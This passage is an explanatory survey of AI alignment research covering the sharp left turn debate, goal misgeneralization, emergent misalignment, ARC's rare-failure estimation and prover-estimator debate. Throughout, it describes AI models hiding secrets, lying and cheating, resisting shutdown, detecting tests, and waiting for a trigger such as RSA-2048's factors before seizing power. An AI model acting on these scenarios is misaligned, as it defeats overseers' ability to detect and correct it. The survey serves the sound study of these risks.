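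In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues made this easier to check by giving models secrets. For example, they trained a language model to write replies that assumed the user was a woman, and to deny knowing this. They then tried to extract the secret with techniques such as writing the first words of a reply and letting the model continue, or reading its internal activity. Many of their techniques helped a second model guess the secret. Because the researchers had planted the secrets, they could tell when a technique had worked, which nobody could do in the vault example. But they chose secrets that people can easily put into words, so their experiment tests whether a model will reveal a human concept it is hiding, and provides little evidence about a model whose concepts have no human equivalent.

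Finding a concept in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues have used to study neural networks, offers a stricter test. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it stores the sum of the first two in a particular group of internal values. She runs it on 1, 2 and 3 and then on 4, 5 and 6. She copies those values from the second run into the first and lets the first run finish. If she is right, the network will answer 12, because it is now adding 9 and 3. The vault's owners could similarly test values that might represent the diamond's location, by altering them and checking whether the predicted video changes as it should. But someone has to propose which values to test, and passing the test wouldn't show that the network has no other, more accurate representation of the location.

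### When the AI's model improves

Most empirical alignment work assumes that models use roughly human concepts. Arb Research lists "a fundamentally humanish ontology is learned" among its assumptions. This is reasonable for models trained on human writing. But if a later system replaces those concepts with better ones, a tool that found the old model's representation of the diamond may find only meaningless numbers in the new one.

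Natural latents provide a partial answer. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory fully explains how they are connected, any natural latent of the old theory can be computed from the new one. Temperature is a good example of a natural latent, because any sizeable portion of a gas reveals the temperature of the rest, and the portions are otherwise roughly independent. Physicists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric. When they learned about molecular motion, they dropped caloric but kept temperature. An AI with even better physics should be able to calculate temperature too.

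It is much less clear that this protects the concepts people care about most. Nobody has shown that "person" or "harm" is a natural latent. "Person" looks promising at present, because people can nearly always tell whether someone is there from a face, a voice or a conversation alone. But this is true only because of what the world happens to contain. A capable AI could fill the world with convincing voices that belong to nobody, or with minds that have no faces. These signs would then no longer be redundant, and people's old predictions would be wrong, so the theorem would no longer apply.

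Academics study a related problem under the names identifiability and extrapolation. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask when variation in data is enough to determine a model's hidden structure, and when that structure determines what will happen under conditions the data didn't include. They offer a common framework for guarantees that researchers in several fields had worked out separately for particular kinds of model. Such guarantees would help when the world changes in ways the model already has variables for, but an AI that invents new variables is a harder case.

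A translation that is good on average can still fail under strong optimization, as an accurate reward model can. Carol's 0.058 bits of uncertainty come almost entirely from coins that are close to fair. For most coins, her two batches have the same winning side, but for a perfectly fair coin the winning sides differ about half the time. An AI that gained from a mismatch and could choose the coin would choose a fair one. The vault's AI could similarly find the few plans that its reporter translates wrongly.

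## Whether alignment survives a sharp rise in capability

A learned goal, an off switch and a translation of an AI's concepts all have to keep working as the AI becomes more capable. Soares expects such safeguards to break in a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in ability across many domains. Much of the dispute over this forecast is about what people can learn about AI from human evolution.

### The argument

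In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that at some point one team's AI will generalize well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and will threaten the world more or less by itself. He thinks it won't need practice at its most impressive feats, just as natural selection didn't have to favour skill at rocket engineering for people to reach the Moon.

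His second premise explains why abilities would spread widely. A system can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from very different tasks, because the same logic underlies them. Once it has learned enough of these lessons, it can do well at tasks unlike any it has practised.

The third premise is that nothing similar pulls a system towards the right goal. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but it has no error to correct when a system with the wrong goal behaves well on every training task.

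Finally, Soares argues that greater ability breaks the restraints developers have already put in place. He imagines a company that trains an AI in many games to let certain characters remove it from play. The AI also learns to leave some of the game world's resources alone and to answer moral questions correctly, so the company decides alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes a much better thinker. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI keeps running, and he expects this to override its trained habit of letting those characters remove it.

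If he is right, developers need a way to keep the system aligned through the jump or to align it again afterwards. The jump doesn't require the AI to redesign itself, just as people outstripped every other animal without being able to redesign their own brains.

The last premise is the easiest to doubt. It assumes that willingness to shut down is a habit that gets in the way of the AI's real goal. If the AI instead wanted its overseers to stay in control, better thinking would help it do so. In another objection, Vivek Hebbar suggested that if developers score an AI by what they truly value, each step of training should improve its values as well as its skills. Soares replied that much of the gain in skill may come from outside training, just as people owe a large part of their abilities to culture and textbooks rather than their genes.

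### What human evolution shows

Natural selection favoured whatever spread a person's genes, but it produced people who want food, sex and company rather than the spread of their genes. The difference hardly mattered until humans became capable enough to invent contraception. Soares treats this as the one real example of a process that built general intelligence, and he fears that AI training will have a similar result.

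The alignment researcher Quintin Pope thinks the example is irrelevant. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) compares how fast genes and brains accumulate information. If a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while selection changes the genes once. In most species, nearly everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies. Once humans could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, human abilities rose sharply because almost all learning had previously been lost between generations, and AI developers don't waste computing power on anything like that scale.

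Pope also denies that people are an example of a system that behaved well in training and badly afterwards, because each person's brain learns afresh from the world it grows up in. An ancient human and a modern one are therefore separate training runs on different data, so it isn't surprising that they want different things.

Quintin Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. He argues that other carmakers can learn almost nothing from its record, since they would never do this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that if such a company had built the world's best cars, its record would be valuable information about whether carmakers notice obvious dangers. Pope replied in the comments that his example was meant to show that two cases can look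 alike on the surface and have entirely different causes.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make AI safe, accepts much of Pope's criticism but still expects a sharp left turn. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that passing ideas on is only one of three things a species needs for science. It also has to pick out the good ideas and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without any new data. They can tell whether an idea makes sense, discard it if it doesn't and start from a better one the next day. In his view, no publicly available model could do this to any significant degree without people as of early 2025.

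He replaces evolution with an imaginary engineer called Ev, who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to have many descendants, so she gives them a taste for sugar and a dislike of pain. She tests the design in Africa at that time, and it works. In 2025 she comes back to find ice cream, video games, hormonal contraception and weight-loss drugs. People still have the brains she designed, but they have changed their surroundings so much that the old drives lead to behaviour she never foresaw. An AI that made its own discoveries would likewise keep giving itself options that its developers had never tested.

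Some critics reply that Ev should be fairly pleased, since humans are numerous, most still want children, and they may one day settle other planets. Byrnes answers that this depends on exactly what Ev wanted, and that she would be surprised either way. His story avoids Pope's main objection because it doesn't depend on evolution's wasted learning, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Soares's. Developers who are surprised by their AI don't necessarily lose control of it, particularly if they check on it more often than Ev, who looks only once in 100,000 years.

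The opposite view is that alignment generalizes further than capability. As Beren Millidge and Pope point out, people can usually say what they want long before anyone knows how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a deadly virus can still oppose making one. An AI that has learned such preferences could apply them to inventions nobody has thought of yet, and ask a person when it isn't sure.

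Byrnes thinks this works as long as people take part in nearly every step, as they do when they use AI as a tool. He doubts they will keep doing so, because an AI running a company has to work out new things in new fields without waiting for approval. Once people step back, the outcome depends on whether the AI's motives survive each change in its ideas. He considers this an open question and leans towards pessimism. He also expects the change to be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years.

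### Right skills, wrong goal

Few researchers study this scenario under Soares's name for it, the "sharp left turn". Most of the posts at the top of the AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page date from 2022. Research on generalization is far more common. Arb Research says that goal misgeneralization is relevant to work as varied as tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples, comparing AI with human learning, and building AI that has no goals.

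In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran skilfully to the old place and ignored the coin.

This is Soares's third premise on a small scale, and a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the premise precise. Suppose two goals call for the same behaviour in every training situation but conflict in some situation outside training. If a training process guarantees only that the agent is capable and does well in training, the agent may have either goal. An agent with the wrong goal will competently do the wrong thing when the two conflict. The lemma proves that training could produce such an agent, but not how likely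 this is.

In many cases, the two goals favor different actions during training, but too rarely to affect the outcome. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a mouse that gets a reward of up to 1 for finding cheese in a maze. Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner of 99 percent of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so developers who stop training when the average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible may end up with this mouse. If the cheese is somewhere else in 90 percent of later mazes, and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each of those, its average loss rises above 0.72.

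Their remedy is minimax regret training, in which an adversary chooses the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best policy, and the mouse learns to make that shortfall, called regret, as small as possible. Against the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and regret would be above 0.8, making it clear that training was unfinished. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the worst-case regret within 0.02 of its minimum, the mouse's average regret is at most 0.02 in any mixture of the available mazes. The proof assumes that the mouse sees the whole maze, which ensures that some policy has no regret in any maze.

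They tested the idea in three simple grid worlds. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless about 10 percent of the training mazes distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1 percent was enough. Every version of the new method succeeded at 1 percent in the cheese-in-the-corner maze. The strongest version succeeded at every nonzero share they tried, down to one maze in 100,000, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible score, which developers won't have for harder tasks.

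A version that estimated the best score from past attempts did worse than ordinary training in one world, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. High scores were hard to reach by chance in the mazes that mattered, so the method underestimated how much better the mouse could have done. The adversary also has to be able to find or build revealing mazes.

A sharp left turn could undermine the assumptions that developers can put the AI in situations that separate the two goals and can reward it correctly there. For an accounting agent, they could build a false set of books, include transfers that no auditor would notice, and penalize the agent for making them. This would help a good deal if the agent believed the books were real, but a more capable agent might recognize the simulation and behave well only inside it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer one reason for hope, which is that more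 capable AI should also make a better adversary.

The next step is to find out which goal a given training process is likely to produce. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents trained in more than 100 different ways, observing each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, to try to predict an agent's behaviour from the sequence of goals in its training. Companies also train language models in several stages, and according to the paper, little is known about how these stages combine.

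### Abrupt changes during learning

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a more general account of which solution a network learns and when that solution might change. Timaeus bases its research on this theory, though some of its founders have since moved to Resolution.

A network can usually solve a task in several ways, and each way corresponds to a region of settings for its internal numbers. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which weights each setting according to how well it explains the data. Suppose the best settings in a region have an average loss, or error, of L. After n data points, the learner has multiplied the weight of each of those settings by e⁻ⁿᴸ.

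The size of the region matters too. Only settings with a loss within about 1/n of the best still count for much, and they take up a share of the space proportional to (1/n)^λ. The number λ measures the solution's complexity. When it is small, many different settings produce nearly the same behaviour. When it is large, the settings have to be just right. Multiplying the two factors gives the region a total weight of about e to the power of minus its cost, where

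cost ≈ nL + λ log n

and the logarithm is the natural one. The first term grows faster than the second, so a learner with little data prefers a simple solution and a learner with enough data prefers an accurate one.

Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 10, and a complex one has L = 0.10 and λ = 50:

| Data points | Cost of the simple solution | Cost of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
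| 10,000 | 1,192 | 1,461 |
| 100,000 | 11,115 | 10,576 |

The costs are equal when 0.01n = 40 log n, which happens near n = 43,000. The change is abrupt because the weights depend exponentially on the costs. If we ignore smaller terms in the formula, the learner favours the simple solution by more than 300 to 1 at 42,000 data points and the complex one by more than 200,000 to 1 at 44,000.

For example, the simple solution might be never to move money without approval, and the complex one to work out when anybody is checking. The complex one would score slightly better, so a learner that had been honest on 42,000 examples could become dishonest after 5 percent more data. But the theory doesn't determine which solution is honest. In the maze, running to the corner might be simple and looking for the cheese complex, and more data would then correct the goal.

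Timaeus hopes to detect such changes as they happen. According to Arb Research, the idea is that new structures leave traces as they form in a network, so developers could predict a dangerous ability or intervene before bad values become fixed. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a small language model. Changes in λ marked stages in what the model learned, beginning with common word pairs and later including the ability to continue a repeated pattern.

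The result about abrupt switches may not carry over to ordinary training. A Bayesian learner compares all the solutions at once, while gradient descent starts from one setting and moves a little at a time. It may never reach the complex solution, or may reach it long after the formula favours it. Its step size and the order of the data also affect where it ends up, and neither appears in the formula. Joar Skalse objected in 2023 that the theory doesn't by itself explain why networks generalize well, because this depends on which behaviours a particular kind of network makes simple. A switch between two solutions to one task is also much narrower than the rise in ability across many fields that Soares describes.

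### How values spread

Experiments on language models give more direct evidence about values. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It gave malicious answers, including claims that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model almost never did.

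In one comparison, a model trained on equally unsafe code stayed well behaved when the user in the examples had asked for the code to teach a class on security. Models trained on the original examples seem to have generalised from the character those examples implied, someone willing to harm a user who trusts them. Inoculation prompting makes use of this. As Arb Research describes it, developers ask for mild misbehaviour during training so that a model that misbehaves there doesn't become more inclined to misbehave everywhere.

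Both sides can cite these results. Training on one narrow task changed the model's conduct across many subjects, which counts against the idea that values are separate habits, each tied to its own training task. If bad conduct spreads this way, good conduct may too, which would help developers, who can't cover every situation in training. But nobody intended the change, and ordinary coding tests would not have revealed it. The experiment also changed the model's values without making it more capable, so it doesn't show what happens when capability rises and the training examples stay the same.

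Byrnes takes his evidence from the human brain, which has already developed open-ended intelligence. He expects future AI to use a kind of reinforcement learning that resembles the brain's but hasn't been invented yet. Most people come to care about others, and he thinks hardwired brain circuits are partly responsible. He wants to find out how these circuits work and how rewards and experience turn into adult values, then adapt some of the circuits for AI.

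This leads back to the problem of matching concepts. Genes can build a sensor for sugar, but they can't contain a reference to "my friend is unhappy", which is a concept each brain learns for itself. Yet something in the brain must connect an inborn reaction to that concept. Explaining how it does so would give AI designers a working example to study.

Even a complete explanation might not be enough. Byrnes fears that artificial companions will satisfy people's social drives without any real people, and he notes that an AI with similar drives could satisfy them that way too. He has suggested that people might accept this uncertainty, as they do with their own descendants, and treat whatever a decent AI comes to want after reflection as good. That would mean giving up on keeping the AI to its developers' intentions. Arb Research estimates that only one to five researchers work full-time on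 his agenda, with money from the Astera Institute.

### What newer models can settle

Newer models are much more capable than the ones Soares and Pope argued about, and the evidence about their alignment is mixed. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 lied and cheated much more often than earlier models. Later that year, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 followed instructions better and refused malicious requests more often. But models had also become much better at noticing tests. When Anthropic tried to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, its rate of misbehaviour in staged situations rose from zero to between 1 and 9 percent.

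Pessimists can fairly conclude that alignment doesn't automatically keep pace with capability, even without a sudden jump. That doesn't mean Soares is right about the mechanism. A model may cheat because its training rewarded finishing the job by any means, which is an ordinary fault that developers can look for and correct.

Optimists can point out that alignment methods have carried over from each generation of models to the next, often with adjustments. Pope predicted this in 2023. He expected methods such as training on human ratings to survive changes in scale and design with normal engineering work, except for tools that depend on the details of a network's internal structure. But success so far can't show what would happen after a much larger jump in capability.

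Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because he expects them from any capable model. He admitted it was awkward that most of the warning signs he expected had already appeared, since people who doubted him in 2022 would probably go on doubting until it was too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might an AI that passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't specify those thresholds in advance. When a reader argued that steady progress was a reason for optimism, Byrnes answered that models from before the turn can't settle the question.

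Still, researchers can test parts of this question by experiment. Pope proposed measuring how much a method for making a model more capable weakens a method for aligning it. Researchers could extend this to a system that keeps learning by itself for months, testing its restraint at intervals. If the restraint faded as the system discovered new options, that would directly support Byrnes's concern, at a level of ability where people could still switch the system off. If the restraint lasted, developers would know that it survived up to that level, provided the system had not learned to recognize the tests.

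## Proving things about trained networks and their oversight

Two programmes seek assurance about ordinary neural networks beyond what behavioural tests provide. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use the numbers inside a network to calculate how often it will fail. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied training methods that would make honesty an AI's best strategy, and several members now continue that work at Resolution.

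### Rare failures

Suppose an AI does something catastrophic on one input in a million. If it handles a billion requests a day, it will fail about a thousand times a day. A tester tries to estimate the failure rate by running the AI on random inputs. Chance typically moves a count of rare events up or down by about its square root, so she needs to see about 100 failures to get within about 10 percent of the true rate, and that takes about 100 million runs. If she can do only 10,000 runs, she will probably see no failures and won't be able to tell a rate of one in a million from one in a trillion.

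A failure that is rare in testing can also become common later. In his talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, gave the example of an AI that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hardly any test inputs today would trigger the failure, but nearly every input in 2032 would.

### Estimating without samples

ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, an estimate of a network's behaviour calculated from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without running the network on examples.

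An artificial neuron might multiply one input by 3 and another by 4, add the results, and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the total is also normal, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron's average output is then 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating that average by running the neuron on 100 random input pairs would typically give an error of about 0.29.

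In a larger network, the signals reaching later layers are related to one another and no longer follow a normal distribution, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. ARC's researchers then make simplifying assumptions, such as treating two quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The result is an estimate, not a proof, and may need to be revised if someone notices something it left out.

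Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, calls such methods mechanistic. He admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC has no clear definition of the word, but the working rule is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. Suppose you want to know what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. You check 1,000 at random and find that 520 do. Ordinary sampling gives 52 percent. A mechanistic estimate starts at 50 percent, since there is no obvious reason to expect either outcome more, and corrects only for the thousand numbers you checked, which brings it to 50.000002 percent. In the same way, good behaviour in a thousand tests would barely change a mechanistic estimate of how an AI behaves elsewhere.

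ARC's target is the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any type of network and any level of accuracy, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, on average over random networks of that type.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, met this target for a simple type of network with random weights. Their method tracks the average signals in the network and how they vary together, updating these estimates layer by layer. It can also include finer corrections for the signals' departure from a normal distribution. They prove that for networks of any fixed depth, sampling takes longer than their method by a factor proportional to the network's width, as long as the required accuracy is fairly high.

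They also tested the method on networks 256 neurons wide. With two hidden layers, its average squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same amount of computation. With four layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling, although the theory predicts they would outperform it again in a wider network.

The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,700 samples require, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent. Sampling would take about 6 million samples to be that accurate. The method continued to outperform every alternative tested until the probability was nearly as low as one in 57 million.

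But networks with random weights don't do anything useful, and the ones that matter for safety are trained. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy another one, it worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect the reason is that their method is only reliable for untrained networks. They hope to treat a trained network as a mixture of structure and randomness, and to find the structure by following how training produced it.

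### Whether strange behaviour always has an explanation

This plan assumes that if a network behaves very differently from a random one, there is a reason someone could point out. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle, a name Christiano credits to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. For example, if a calculation predicts that a search program will succeed 1 percent of the time, but the program succeeds 99 percent of the time, the calculation must have left out something about the program.

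In 2025, ARC published the computational no-coincidence conjecture, a version precise enough for mathematicians to try to prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits so that no two inputs have the same output. A circuit that takes 30 bits has about a million possible inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit is random, roughly one in 1,024 of these should have an output that also ends in ten zeros, or about a thousand in total. The probability that none do is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

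According to the conjecture, a fast checking program could accept every circuit that has no such inputs, if given a reasonably short piece of advice about that circuit. It would accept at most 1 percent of random circuits, whatever the advice. The advice can be much weaker than a proof that the circuit has no such inputs, because the program may accept some random circuits, and practically all of those will have such inputs. If even this weaker claim is false, a network might also do something astonishing that has no explanation short enough to use.

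If it's true, ARC still has to find the explanations. ARC's older post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* named finding them as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. Winer uses the game-playing system AlphaZero to illustrate one difficulty. The rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a list of random numbers are enough to reproduce the network, so a very short explanation exists, but using it would mean retraining the network. He suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

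Another difficulty is that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, examining them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. Winer concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this step, and says continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

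Christiano now leads this effort. He returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026, after advising governments and AI developers. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that computational behaviour very likely always has a good explanation. But he sees less than a 50 percent chance that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

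### A former researcher's objections

The most detailed criticism of ARC comes from David Matolcsi, who worked there from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi points out that some facts a language model learns, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", have no deeper explanation. ARC's method has to allow for such facts without treating "this model always behaves nicely when asked" as one of them, since an AI could behave that way while hiding a plan to misbehave later. ARC hoped at the time to choose what to explain by scoring explanations on how much of the important behaviour they accounted for. Matolcsi couldn't see how such a score would lead ARC to explain scheming, which has no effect on a model's performance in training, while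 ignoring the countless other things that have no effect either.

A researcher newly back at ARC in 2026, evidently Christiano, replied that the plan had changed. ARC used to think it might have to treat "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact about chess. It now intends to explain everything that follows from computation alone, including how much less often a program wins after losing its queen. It would accept brute facts only about the outside world, and would prefer the simplest ones that account for the data. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also now hopes to find one explanation of the whole network, instead of choosing which behaviours to explain. This explanation would have roughly as many parameters as the network and help answer almost any question about it.

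This plan is clearer and more demanding than the one Matolcsi criticized. Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge it. Another ARC researcher had already conceded to him that any realistic use for alignment would have to deal with facts about the world. That researcher had more modest hopes, and thought a method that could convincingly explain neural networks at all would probably be useful for something.

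In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi raises separate doubts about estimating the chance of rare catastrophes. Suppose an AI turns dangerous only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each of these occurs in two prompts out of 10,000. If they are independent, the chance of all three together is 8 in a trillion. But unkind prompts may often be untrue as well, and studying the network can't reveal how often people write prompts that are both. ARC answers that it only needs to know as much about such connections as the model has learned. Matolcsi spent over a year at ARC without working out what that standard means.

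Matolcsi's hardest case comes from Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has found. An AI could decide to behave well until someone shows it those primes and then seize power. It would recognize them at once by multiplying them. The primes are so extremely unlikely to appear in any set of test inputs that people could describe today that training the AI to reduce its estimated risk would not change the plan. Matolcsi says that ARC accepts this and has no proposed solution.

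At the time, he could also cite poor results. An early ARC method had done worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to cause the rare event and then corrects for the oversampling. The 2026 results are better, but only for networks that haven't learned anything. They don't bring ARC much closer to answering the question Matolcsi posed as a test of how often ChatGPT, given ten random words, would write a long reply that ends with a threat to kill the user.

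### A debate that honest systems can win

UK AISI's alignment team tried to get guarantees from the training process without explaining what is inside the network. It worked on debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. If every claim in an argument rests on ten smaller ones, and the debaters go six levels deep, the argument has a million claims at the lowest level. The judge examines only one of these, which the debaters reach by repeatedly narrowing down where they disagree. For this to work, an honest debater has to be able to find the flaw in a dishonest argument.

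Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how debate can fail. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It splits the possible divisors up to the number's square root into a million ranges and claims separately for each range that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows that the number isn't prime, because quick tests show this without finding the factors, but it doesn't know which range to challenge. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either, so questioning it more closely won't help.

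In June 2025, UK AISI announced a new version, prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind had developed with Geoffrey Irving and others. It gives the two systems different jobs:

1. The prover answers a question and breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
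4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge, and training rewards them according to the result.

The estimator can discount a flawed argument without finding the flaw. Suppose a dishonest prover offers an argument that depends on all 1,000 of its steps being true. About 1 percent of the steps are false, but nobody can identify which ones, so the estimator gives every step a 99 percent probability of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent, and the estimator gives the argument almost no weight. The prover could win only by showing that one of the probabilities is wrong, and it can't identify the false steps either.

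A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover by assigning a probability of 99 percent to each of 1,000 true steps. Each probability is only slightly too low, so the prover gains little by challenging any one of them, but together they make a sound argument look worthless.

The proof therefore assumes that the honest prover has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. For example, a conclusion might rest on 1,000 measurements and hold as long as 600 of them are correct. Lowering the probability that each measurement is correct to 99 percent would hardly affect the conclusion. To discredit it, the estimator would have to give probabilities of 60 percent or less, and the prover could then expose a large error. Under this assumption, an honest system can win with about as much computing power as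 its opponent. Nobody knows how many important questions in science or AI research have stable arguments. A long mathematical proof with no redundant steps doesn't look stable, for instance, although a computer could check it separately.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Irving and his colleagues want to build an asymptotic guarantee on protocols like this. Under such a guarantee, a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if certain quantities, such as the amount of data or training time, are large enough. The guarantee may not specify how large. For example, if the chance of a dishonest answer after N debates is C/√N, reducing it to 0.1 percent takes a million debates if C is 1 and a trillion if C is 1,000.

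In its launch announcement, Resolution notes that such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It plans to prove what follows from certain assumptions about the training process, and then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as it can. It doesn't aim to prove the guarantees for neural networks.

One of the main assumptions is that training converges. The theorems about debate describe an equilibrium, a point at which neither system can do better by changing its strategy. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems for outside researchers, acknowledges that the guarantees hold only if training gets close enough to that point. Training may instead settle on a strategy that is better only than similar ones. A system that wanted to keep its current strategy could also avoid trying the alternatives that training would reward.

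A protocol's guarantee may also allow dishonesty in a small share of cases, ε. If ε is 0.1 percent, an AI that makes a million decisions could be dishonest in a thousand of them, and it might choose the thousand that matter most. Continuing to train the AI while people use it can limit the average error but doesn't rule out a single disastrous error. UK AISI asks whether designers could limit what the AI can do in the cases the guarantee doesn't cover, or let it decline to answer when it isn't confident.

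In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched how a company might use debate to argue that an AI doing research for it wouldn't sabotage the work. The company would have to show that the AI had become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it would stay honest once deployed, and that the work could tolerate some errors. The theorems about debate mainly support the second claim, so the company would need experiments or further theory to support the others.

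### From the institute to Resolution

When Irving left UK AISI to co-found Resolution in June 2026, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau left the alignment team with him. Their co-founders from Timaeus included Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in mathematics to work on singular learning theory. Resolution launched as Sequent, but two weeks later Irving announced that they were dropping that name because a friend's formal verification company was already using it.

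The founders used the heading "Alignment is not on track", but wrote below it only that it was unclear whether alignment would be ready in time. They consider most safety methods at AI companies reactive, because the methods can work but offer no principled way to predict when they will fail. They also think the companies' research has narrowed to too few ideas. They chose to stay independent partly because, as they put it, "We might need to yell". Even so, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the new organization in *Import AI 461*, citing its independence as one reason.

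Resolution's research bets cover five broad areas:

- overseeing AI systems that people can't judge directly, including through debate
- learning theory
- heuristic explanations of the kind ARC studies
- game theory, including agent foundations
- personas, the simple patterns that seem to underlie much of a model's behaviour

The founders don't think any one of these is likely to succeed by itself, but they hope progress in one will fill gaps in another. For example, debate is useless if the honest equilibrium exists but practical training never reaches it, and learning theory might show which equilibria training can reach. Debate could help decide what behaviour to train for, which learning theory doesn't address.

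Within a few months, Resolution had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. The full grant from Coefficient Giving would slightly exceed the $100–150 million Resolution had first hoped to raise. Resolution has no other funder yet and plans to give a small part of the money to outside researchers.

UK AISI has lost its best-known debate theorist and several of his colleagues. It still has its published agenda for outside theorists and the Alignment Project, a grant programme that supported Wu and colleagues' work at ARC. Some of the expertise was always outside AISI. Arb Research, for example, lists Brown-Cohen among the safety researchers at Google DeepMind.

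### Whether a pessimist would be satisfied

The guarantee for debate probably would not hold if a system's abilities rose suddenly, the situation that concerns Soares. The theorem assumes two systems with similar computing power that have both finished learning the game. If the prover improved faster than the estimator, the guarantee would no longer apply until training caught up. Irving takes this kind of change seriously. According to Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, he expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence.

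The debate protocol also requires human judges to be right about the smallest claims, or wrong only in ways the theorem allows for. That is plausible for "this program returns 7 when given 3" but much less so for "the patient would have wanted this". Debate could then reach a confident conclusion that rests on a mistake about what people value. An AI could also give honest answers throughout training and still have goals that its developers never asked about.

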